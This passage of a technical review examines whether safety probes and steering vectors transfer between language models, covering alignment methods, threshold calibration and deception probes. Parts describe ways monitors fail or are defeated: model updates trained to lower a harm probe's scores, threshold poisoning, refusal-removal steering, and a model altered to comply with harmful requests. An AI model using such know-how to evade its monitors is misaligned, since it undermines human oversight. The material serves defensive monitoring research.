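Gabriel and colleagues also asked whether a question's position in the shared space predicts if a model will answer it correctly. Pythia, one of the transformers, got a question and its nearest neighbour both right or both wrong 90% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But a question's category was almost enough to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly, because Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of the 24 factual ones right.

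On the factual questions alone, agreement was 83%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 77% expected by chance. A second set of factual questions gave a similar result. The two sets contained only three and five wrong answers, so a weak signal could have gone undetected. Still, this is a clear example of how a property of the text can be mistaken for a property of the model's state, as Ashuach and colleagues found with question difficulty.

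### Aligning spaces without paired texts

All these methods run the same texts through every model, which gives paired vectors. Alignment without pairs is mainly useful when someone has stored vectors from a model but can't run it. It is also a demanding test of how much geometry two models share, because it can use only the shape of each model's cloud of points.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced a method called vec2vec for embedding models. They trained networks that carry vectors from either of two models into a shared space and out again, using a million texts for one model and a different million for the other. The training has four goals that make up for the missing pairs:

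- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones to a second network trained to tell them apart, and the same should hold inside the shared space.
- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- So should a vector translated to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

On new questions and answers from the same collection, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, the rate was 1% to 60% for all but one pair. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

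*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar or better results on the same pairs of models with a linear map. The method groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, then matches clusters between the models by how similar each is to the other clusters in its own model. The matched cluster centres serve as anchors. The method describes each text by its similarity to the anchors, pairs it with an average of the texts that have the most similar descriptions in the other model, and fits a Procrustes rotation to the pairs. Repeating the pairing and fitting improves the map. The process takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU.

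Later tests on other kinds of model were less successful. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, searched for the rotation that best overlays two clouds of points. When they stitched together two image classifiers of the same design, a rotation fitted without pairs gave 96.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 96.8% for one fitted on pairs. For word vectors and for CLIP, which embeds both images and text, the method often still needed some pairs.

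Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, tried to align 21 pairs of image and text encoders, using five random seeds for each pair. They counted an alignment as a failure if, on average, more than 5% of captions ranked above an image's true caption. vec2vec failed in all 105 runs and mini-vec2vec in 102. The best existing method that aligned one pair at a time failed in 68.

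Their own method had no failures. It combines all the image encoders into one space and all the text encoders into another, which is easy because encoders of the same kind can process the same inputs. It then searches for a single rotation between the two spaces without using paired data. A new encoder can join through a Procrustes fit to the space for its kind, without another search. This is good evidence that using a collection of models can make an unpaired search more reliable, although none of these studies tried to align the inner layers of two generative language models.

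On specialised material (radiology images and molecules), even the combined spaces produced alignments no better than guessing. Rotations fitted on true pairs did much better, but the wrong maps scored higher on the search criterion than the correct ones, so searching longer wouldn't have helped. Yin and colleagues could detect these failures without pairs by checking whether maps between other encoders matched the same items.

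## Do reading directions transfer better than steering directions?

Reading directions, which probes use, seem to transfer better than steering directions, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. When Sadeghi and Becker moved both kinds between the same models, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance and steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Several other studies have moved steering vectors between models without testing probes, so they are only indirect evidence about safety probes.

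### Why steering is a different test

People cite steering results in support of probe transfer. If a harmfulness vector from one model makes another model produce harmful text, the map between them seems to have matched harmfulness in the two models. A probe should be able to use the same match.

A probe needs a direction along which activations vary with the concept, even if the model never uses that information, whereas steering needs a direction that the model's later layers use. Suppose a model stores toxicity in two coordinates and its later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate would detect toxicity, but steering along that coordinate would not change the model's output.

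Sadeghi and Becker found that, within single models, a direction can detect well but steer weakly, or steer despite detecting poorly. At their usual probe setting, which was close to the best one for detection, truthfulness probes changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding it still changed Gemma's behaviour.

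Steering can also succeed because a large enough vector in any direction disrupts the model, which may then stop doing whatever it was about to do. The usual control is to steer with a random direction, ideally one that disrupts the model on unrelated text as much as the tested direction does.

Part of a steering vector's effect is also specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B towards ten traits, such as a fondness for an animal. Each model's vector made it better at predicting text it had written with that trait. The vectors helped less reliably with the other model's text, and OLMo's made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict. A map fitted on what two models have in common might lose this model-specific part, so we should expect steering to lose some of its effect in transfer even when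 the models share the concept.

### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

The most striking steering results come from Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They moved vectors for eleven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and harmfulness, among three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they fitted each map between models by least squares on the same contrasting texts that defined the concept. They then repeated it with maps fitted on a different concept's texts. The table shows the share of harmful outputs, with one figure for each of the two source models.

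| Target | Unsteered | Own vector | Transferred, map from harmfulness texts | Transferred, map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

The near-perfect results in the fourth column are weaker evidence than they look. With fewer texts than source coordinates, least squares can usually fit every pair exactly, so that F sᵢ = tᵢ for each text. Applying F to the source's mean difference gives

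F(mean of s on positives − mean of s on negatives) = mean of t on positives − mean of t on negatives

which is the target's own mean difference. This would happen even if the source activations were random numbers. Huang and colleagues used mean differences for seven of the concepts, and the transferred vectors often behaved almost identically to the native ones. For survival instinct in Llama 2, for example, the native vector raised the average probability of the matching answer to 60.00%, and the two transferred vectors raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%. For harmfulness and the other three concepts they used a principal component of the differences, which such a map would turn into a weighted sum of the target's own labelled differences.

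The last column of the table is a fairer test because its maps were fitted without texts about the concept being transferred. With these maps, harmful outputs averaged 51%, compared with 94% for the maps fitted on harmfulness texts. The 51% is still far above the rate for the unsteered models, so the maps transfer something general. Across all the concepts and measures in the paper's tables, 22 of 108 results with these maps were worse than no steering, compared with 10 of 108 with the concept's own maps. Some of those failures are for concepts where the native vector didn't work either.

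Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the learned map with a random matrix. For most concepts, the probability of choosing the answer that matched the concept, out of two options, moved to about 50%. This made the random map look successful wherever the model had started well below 50%. In Qwen2, for instance, the probability of an answer that favoured coordinating with other AIs rose from 9% to about 50%, while Qwen2's own vector raised it only to 11%. The vector produced by the random map had probably just stopped the model from telling the answers apart.

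In another experiment, a vector from Qwen2 0.5B made Qwen2 7B produce harmful text more than 85% of the time, although the same concept vector never raised the small model's rate above 54%. Small models may therefore represent a concept better than their behaviour suggests. However, the map between the two models also came from the concept's own texts, so much of the vector's strength may have come from the larger model.

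### From small models to large ones

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted their maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on general text, which avoids that problem. For the base models they used ten million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection, and for the chat versions they mixed in conversations. They computed a vector for removing refusals from 128 ordinary and 128 harmful instructions, then transferred it in both directions between the two model sizes. At each steering strength, GPT-4.1 rated 15 responses to harmful requests. The transferred vectors had about the same effect as vectors computed in the target model itself.

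This result is harder to interpret because Bello and colleagues describe adding the map's constant shift to the transferred vector, although the shift should cancel for a steering vector. Adding it gives every transferred vector the same component, whatever the concept, and that component could produce some of the general effect that a random control is meant to detect.

They also compared native and transferred steering of Gemma 9B on multiple-choice tasks. For each question they measured how strongly the steered model favoured one answer, and the two sets of values were highly correlated on most tasks. But both sets come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate perfectly with no steering at all. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the transferred vector had much effect.

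In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between models without running any text through them. They used each model's readout matrix, which has one row, an output vector, for each token. Models in the same family share a vocabulary, so their rows can be paired by token. Lee and colleagues fitted a least-squares map to 100,000 of these pairs and applied it to steering vectors from the models' inner layers.

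This can work because adding a token's output vector to the final activation raises that token's score. A vector added at an earlier layer can remain in the residual stream to the end and raise the same scores. The map therefore preserves a steering vector's tendency to favor certain words. For example, when Lee and colleagues moved a vector for short-term thinking from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model, the tokens closest to the transferred vector included "simpler" and "immediate".

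For seven behaviours, vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama models mostly shifted the 8B model's answers along a curve similar to that of its own vector. In the GPT-2 family, transferred toxicity vectors usually reduced toxic text about as much as native ones on 1,199 prompts. Lee and colleagues compared these results with unsteered models but not with random directions. The method also favours information the model is about to output, but a safety probe in a middle layer may depend on information that never shows up in the next token, such as what the user intends to do with an answer.

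All these pairs are within one family, where transfer is easier. Even then, linear maps may not always be enough. Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used nonlinear maps and reported mixed or negative results for affine ones.

### A safety direction for image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a safety direction from a language model to image generators. This is the steering study closest to the safety problem, because they fitted the map between models without any unsafe data.

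They began with 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a pavement and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse there. They averaged the differences between the source model's activations on the safe and unsafe prompts to get a direction from unsafe to safe. They fitted the map on 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and image captions, then added the transferred direction to the output of the generator's text encoder, the network that processes the prompt.

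To test the direction, they gave each generator 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate images and counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. These are the rates of unsafe images with Llama 3.1 8B as the source.

| Steering | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
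| Native direction | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Transferred by ridge regression | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Transferred by rotation | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

The direction transferred with the ridge map nearly matched the native direction on all four generators. On the two Flux models, a random direction had almost no effect, so the transferred direction must carry information about unsafe content. On the other two, a random direction achieved 73% and 62% of the native direction's reduction in unsafe images, but the transferred direction reduced them further and did less damage to ordinary images.

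Some of rotation's apparent advantage over the native direction comes from damaging the images. On Z-Image-Turbo, rotation almost eliminated unsafe output, but it raised the standard measure of distance from real images from 31.7 to 73.5. The ridge map raised it only to 42.2. A low unsafe rate alone therefore doesn't show that a map has found the right direction.

The jump from language to images is also smaller than it sounds, because the steering acts on text encoders, which are themselves language networks. Two of the four come from the Qwen family. Poppi and colleagues also steered a video generator in both directions. The unsafe rate was about 75% when they pushed backwards at strength 3 and about 7% when they pushed forwards at strength 5. General damage alone probably wouldn't depend so much on the sign. These results are good evidence that a map fitted only on harmless text can transfer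 a safety-related direction, but they don't show how well a probe transferred the same way would separate unsafe prompts from safe ones.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between the same models

Sadeghi and Becker tested this directly with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using one layer about 44% of the way through each model. They moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models, each by its own transfer rule. The probes had to distinguish true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews.

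For steering, they measured how far the transferred mean difference shifted the model's preference towards the true answer, or towards positive words after a review. To stop a vector from looking effective just because it disturbed the model more, they compared all vectors at the same side effect:

K = average over neutral sentences of sumᵥ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p₁(v)]

Here p₀(v) is the probability of next token v without steering, and p₁(v) is its probability with steering. K is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. This controls disruption on 200 neutral sentences, though a vector could still be more disruptive on the test questions.

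The table gives the share of the target model's native performance that each transferred direction kept. For probes, performance is the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5.

| Source and target | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
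| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases. Every case involves two of the same three models, so the cases are not independent, and an oddity in one model can affect many of them.

Sadeghi and Becker also set a rule for classifying the results before running the experiment. A direction counted as strongly shared if it kept at least 80%, and as weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. One case showed strong sharing for probes and weak sharing for steering, two showed strong sharing for both, and nine were inconclusive. Most of the nine were inconclusive because steering fell between 50% and 80%. The rule doesn't show whether probes or steering transferred better in those cases, but the predicted sharp split between them mostly failed to appear.

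### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The share of AUROC kept understates the probes' losses here, because the native probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, close to the maximum. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also converted the scores to a measure of separation called d′:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. For truthfulness moved from Llama to Qwen, AUROC falls from about 0.96 to 0.87. That keeps 81% of the AUROC above chance but only 65% of d′, and the transferred probe misranks about 13% of pairs instead of 4%.

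On this scale, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of d′ across the 12 cases and did better than steering in 9 of them instead of 11. The averages implied by the published scores show no advantage for probes on sentiment, where probes kept about 74% of d′ and steering vectors kept about 75% of their effect. For truthfulness, the figures are about 73% and 58%. The evidence that reading directions transfer better therefore comes mostly from truthfulness, and even there it compares a distance between classes with a change in behaviour.

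### What the controls add

Probes moved by the steering rule failed in Gemma, as described earlier, but kept 62% to 87% of their above-chance performance in the eight cases where the target was Llama or Qwen. A researcher who tested only Llama and Qwen could hardly notice that the steering rule is the wrong one for moving probes.

The reverse mistake, moving steering vectors by the probe rule, reduced steering in all 12 cases. Gemma's mean differences had almost no effect on the other models when moved this way, but kept 62% to 81% of the native effect when moved by the correct rule. This makes sense because the probe rule preserves what a direction detects, and Gemma's mean difference is a poor probe, though a usable steering vector.

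A rotation did clearly worse than ridge regression in only two cases, both sentiment probes moved into Gemma. The probe from Llama kept 57% with the rotation and 86% with ridge regression, and the probe from Qwen kept 76% and 91%. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test steering with the rotation, so their results don't show whether a better-behaved map would close the gap.

The two sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma kept 72% and 70% of the native steering effect, even though they were no closer to Gemma's own mean difference than a control made with shuffled labels. One pointed slightly away from Gemma's mean difference, with a cosine of −0.17. Sadeghi and Becker think most of that mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and that the transferred vectors avoid those directions. A transferred vector can therefore steer well without matching the native vector, so its effect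 on behaviour isn't a reliable measure of how well the two models' directions agree.

### Good probes from poorly fitting maps

The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Even so, every probe kept at least 81% of its above-chance AUROC.

These results are compatible because only mapping errors along the probe's direction affect its score. A probe can also recover a concept from several correlated directions in the target, so the map doesn't have to match every one.

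Steering is more sensitive than reading to errors in the transferred direction. Some components of a transferred vector may produce the intended change while others only disturb the model, and all of them contribute to the side effects. If only 60% of a vector's length lies along the useful direction, adding it has about 60% of the effect of adding an equally long vector that lies entirely along that direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that a simple calculation of this kind closely predicted how strongly different native truthfulness directions steered Llama and Qwen.

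They acknowledge that poor map fit could therefore explain some of the loss in steering. But the fit doesn't predict which cases lose most. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma had the highest R² on the concept texts (0.25 and 0.26) but kept the smallest shares of steering (53% and 44%). The map from Gemma to Qwen had the lowest R² (0.13) and kept the largest share (69%).

### Can a transferred probe tell what the target doesn't know?

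Truthfulness and sentiment are text properties in these experiments, because the labels describe an answer or a review that the model reads. Sadeghi and Becker also tested a model-state property called "unknown". They asked each model 4,000 factual questions about people, places and works from the PopQA dataset, and allowed it to reply "I don't know". For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and five sampled answers. If none of the six was correct, they labelled the question as unknown to that model.

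The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. The steering vector pushes the model towards abstaining. The table shows the transferred results, with native results in brackets. The steering columns give the rise in abstentions on questions where the target model had given a wrong and inconsistent answer.

| Source and target | Probe AUROC | Share kept | Rise from steering | Rise from a random direction |
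|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.910 (0.945) | 92% | 12 points (30) | 9 points |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.897 (0.933) | 92% | 10 points (18) | 1 point |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.870 (0.915) | 89% | 13 points (44) | 7 points |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.892 (0.933) | 91% | 7 points (18) | 1 point |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.893 (0.915) | 95% | 14 points (44) | 7 points |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.928 (0.945) | 96% | 24 points (30) | 9 points |

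Reading directions transfer much better than steering directions here, and the advantage also holds in all six pairs on the d′ scale. The steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of the native effect, but these figures overstate transfer relative to the probe figures, which subtract what guessing would achieve. Subtracting the effect of a random push from the steering figures lowers the range to about 14% to 71%. A random push could account for most of the effect of Llama's vector on Qwen.

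The probe result is the best in the study, but a probe that only detected questions that are hard for every model would also do well. The result seems the most relevant to safety because each model has its own labels for which questions it can't answer. However, those labels agree moderately across models, with a Cohen's κ of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A rough calculation shows how well. Suppose two models fail on the same share of questions, and someone predicts the target's failures by simply looking up whether the source failed. This yes-or-no prediction has an AUROC of

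0.5 + κ/2

on the target's labels. With κ between 0.56 and 0.65, that is 0.78 to 0.83, or about 63% to 75% of the native probes' advantage over guessing. The lookup uses no information about the target's activations. A graded estimate of difficulty would probably do better still, because it could also rank questions within the "failed" and "succeeded" groups.

The choice of questions makes difficulty easy to detect. Sadeghi and Becker drew equal numbers from four levels of popularity, so the subjects ranged from well known to obscure. Abstentions also made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" class, depending on the model. A probe could get many of the labels right by detecting unfamiliar names, and a name's unfamiliarity is close to a property of the text. Sadeghi and Becker don't report how well question difficulty alone predicts the labels, so shared difficulty could account for most of the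 89% to 96% that the transferred probes kept.

One result suggests that transferred probes also detect something about the target itself. Sadeghi and Becker separated uncertain errors, where the model rarely repeated its wrong answer, from confident errors, where it nearly always did. Transferred probes flagged 15 to 32 percentage points more of the uncertain errors than of the confident ones, compared with 21 to 32 points for native probes. Whether an error counts as uncertain or confident depends on the target's own behaviour, and often differs between source and target. In one pair, only 9% of the source's confident errors were also confident errors for the target.

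Even this is weak evidence, because obscure questions may tend to produce uncertain answers in every model. The spread of the target's probabilities for the first token of its answer, a simpler measure, also separated the two kinds of error better than the native probes did, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71.

The existing labels would allow a more decisive test on questions that only one of the two models can answer, the kind that Ashuach and colleagues singled out. On those questions, a transferred probe that detects only shared difficulty should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A probe that mostly predicts which questions the source model can answer should fall below 0.5, because the source's labels are the reverse of the target's. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would mean that the probe had detected something about the target's own ability to answer.

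## When is a transferred safety probe worth using?

A transferred probe is worth using when it detects a property of the text, the original labelled examples are unavailable, and running a second model on all traffic would cost too much. Even then, it needs a new threshold and a check against labelled examples from the new model. For deception, published experiments don't yet show that a map transfers any information beyond what is already available from the text.

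### Training a new probe instead

The simplest alternative is to train a native probe. Lee and Kondor compared the AUROCs of the two options for toxicity and sentiment, training the native probes on 25 or 500 labelled examples.

| Target | Concept | Transferred, no target labels | Native, 25 labels | Native, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Toxicity | 0.952 | 0.705 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Sentiment | 0.966 | 0.780 | 0.958 |
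| Mistral 7B | Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.685 | 0.912 |
| Mistral 7B | Sentiment | 0.972 | 0.846 | 0.975 |

The transferred probes clearly beat native probes trained on 25 labels and roughly matched those trained on 500. But toxic examples are rare in this dataset, so a random sample of 500 contains only about 38, while the full training set has about 383. The comparison with 500 labels therefore doesn't apply to a developer who still has the full training set.

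Sometimes the labelled texts are unavailable, for example because a company shared its probe but not its data, or deleted users' messages for privacy. If the source model's saved activations and their labels survive, the developer can use the source-to-target map to predict the target's activations and train a new probe on them. This adapts the probe to the target's coordinates, but the predicted activations omit anything in the target's activations that can't be predicted from the source's. A direction that separates the classes well in training may therefore be noisy on the target's real activations.

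A few target labels are better used to test a transferred probe than to retrain it. When Lee and Kondor adapted the transferred probes with 25 labels, AUROC fell in all four cases. For toxicity on Mistral, for example, it fell from 0.926 to 0.877.

For some concepts, a developer may not need activations. Lee and Kondor also trained a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. Trained on all the labels, it detected jailbreaking with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.934 for the probe transferred to Qwen2.5 3B. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of 50 telltale words. Even after they balanced the vocabulary of the two classes, the word counter scored 0.828 and the probe 0.778. For toxicity, the probe scored higher than the word counter both before balancing (0.951 to 0.904) and after (0.852 to 0.706). A word counter also works on any model's text without changes,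 so it is an easy baseline to run against any transferred probe applied to text.

### Letting the old model read the new one's output

A developer can also keep the old model and run it, with its probe, on the new model's output. This requires no map between the models and no new labels.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested this with probes for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They had Claude, with web search, mark which names, dates and citations in long answers were fabricated. They then trained a probe, along with small adapters inside the model, for each of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When a probe's model read another model's answers, the probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better,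 and every probe did better on text from smaller models. A well-informed model can detect most fabrications from the text, without access to the internal state of the model that wrote it.

Smaller readers can also work. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, compared seven open models as readers and found that their AUROCs were within 2.3 percentage points of one another, though the models varied eighteen-fold in size. Their method also works on text from closed models such as GPT-4, whose activations outsiders can't see. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), some kinds of classifier located the start of hallucinations in Mistral 7B's text slightly better using activations from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters than using Mistral's own. Simpler classifiers did slightly better with Mistral's activations.

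The model's own confidence is another baseline for detecting wrong answers, and it requires no probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence beat activation probes in all six models with more than 410 million parameters, by 0.087 AUROC in Qwen2.5 7B. Obeso and colleagues found the reverse for long answers, where a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 and the best confidence measure scored 0.71. On short trivia questions, though, the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions scored 0.94 and its linear probe scored 0.92. So a transferred probe for trivia errors, like those MATCHA transferred, should have to beat the target model's own confidence.

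A map mainly saves computation compared with a reader, which has to process all the text again. The map doesn't obviously improve accuracy, since a probe moved by ridge regression only approximates the scores the reader would compute. It could do better mainly if the target's activations contain information that the text doesn't, such as an intention the model hasn't expressed.

Tests on text that the target writes don't necessarily measure this. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used anchors to move probes among several model families. They joined the activations of all layers into one vector before comparing texts with the anchors, so they didn't have to match layers between models. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the same-model probes' AUROC advantage over chance. In the safety tests,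 each model wrote replies to risky prompts, and the probe had to predict whether a reply was unsafe. When the source model was chosen by how well its probe transferred to other known models, AUROC was 0.864 and 0.836 on two datasets, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the same model. But the labels came from Llama Guard, a separate model that read the prompts and replies, so a reader of the text could by definition have matched them perfectly.

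Bakker and Louizos also predicted whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct when the model had written only 128 tokens of it. Correctness depends more on the model, although hard problems are probably hard for all models. Their weakest transfer was on TruthfulQA, where probes for the correct answer fell from 0.891 to 0.725, even though same-model probes detected it well. A target model can therefore hold the information in a form that the source model's probe can't use.

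### Why a good AUROC can hide a poor monitor

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. A live monitor has to use a strict threshold. If positive and negative scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate r is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − r))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The first term inside the brackets is the separation measure d′, and the second is the distance in standard deviations from the negative average to the threshold.

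| AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.97 | 63% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% |

In the earlier example, a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.90 kept about 85% of the above-chance performance of a native probe with an AUROC of 0.97. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the transferred probe would catch fewer than half as many positives as the native one.

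This problem is worse when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe with an AUROC of 0.97 catches 63 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 160 is correct. The probe can still be useful as a first stage that passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier, as in Anthropic's system, but the harmful exchanges it misses never reach that classifier.

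Real probes follow the formula fairly closely. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts. At 1% false alarms, a probe with an AUROC of 0.917 caught 40% of harmful prompts and one with 0.970 caught 71%, which are 4 and 8 percentage points more than the formula gives. A small gain in AUROC can also bring a large gain in detection. Sim and Park improved AUROC by 0.014 by combining evidence from several layers, and at 3% false alarms their probe caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts. If a transfer study reports only AUROC, a developer can't tell how many harmful requests the probe would catch.

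### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim measured how often an old threshold fails after a model update. They set a threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests. It rose from 1.01% to 15.12% between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model instead reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%, although AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

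A probe can still need a new threshold when it is transferred through a learned map. Shire and Kim fitted maps from each updated model's activations back to the original's, and the old probes' AUROCs passed a published standard in every case. But the false-alarm rate was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. These were successive versions and fine-tunes of the same models, so a probe moved between model families should need a new threshold at least as much.

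The remedy is to run known benign prompts through the target model and move the threshold until the probe flags the intended share of them. With 1,000 stored prompts and an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the new threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. In Shire and Kim's nine tests of this method, false-alarm rates returned on average to within 2% of the intended rate, or 0.98% to 1.02% for an intended rate of 1%. Any single sample is less exact, because when ten false alarms are expected, chance alone will often produce anything from four to sixteen.

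Someone has to know that these prompts are benign, so they are not strictly unlabelled. Using live traffic is riskier. Shire and Kim used it to keep the threshold at the same rank among scores before and after the update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both times. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the threshold rose too, which made the monitor more lenient, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

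Deliberate tampering is even worse. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 benign prompts with harmful ones chosen for their high scores, the new threshold was higher than the score of every remaining benign prompt, and the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

A developer also needs labelled positives from the target to measure how much the probe detects, because even a random direction, with its threshold reset the same way, would flag exactly 1% of benign prompts. A working probe may also catch less after the reset, as in the Mistral update above, where detection fell from 40% to 35%. A hundred positives are enough to estimate a detection rate of 63% to within about 10 percentage points, so checking a transferred text probe takes far fewer labels than training a good one.

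### What later training does to a transferred probe

Any later training of the target model can make a transferred probe less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning usually changes the direction a probe should read but seldom erases the signal. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. Training aimed at privacy did the most damage to probes for private information.

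Safety training can therefore make safety probes especially unreliable. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on a general instruction dataset and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate rose to 1.6 times the target after the general training and to 21 times the target after the safety training.

After each update, the developer can refit the map using only unlabelled text and then reset the threshold. But neither step would reliably reveal an update designed to defeat the probe. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm while leaving the model's other behaviour nearly unchanged. For one of three categories, most attempts passed both an AUROC check and a check on benign scores. Testing on a small private set of labelled harmful prompts detected these updates, which is another reason to keep some labels.

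Sometimes a model's behaviour changes but the activations the probe reads do not. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions that developers had altered to remove refusals. Some alterations collapsed the separation between harmful and harmless content in the activations, and others rotated it. One altered version, DarkIdol, kept the separation and its direction but complied with 97% of harmful requests. A transferred probe could still identify harmful prompts on such a model, but it wouldn't detect that the model had stopped refusing most of them.

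### How well deception probes generalise within one model

Deception probes make many mistakes even before transfer. In the best-known training method, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), the model reads the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. But it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

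Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. AUROC averaged 0.689, but it was 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. Probes trained on part of each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although some of that may come from cues specific to each set. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training statements did, so a probe trained this way seems to learn a particular kind of dishonesty from its instructions.

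*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found even poorer generalisation in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table gives AUROCs for the paper's logistic-regression probe at two depths. The last column is for a probe that was trained on part of the same test set and read the model's activations on a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive.

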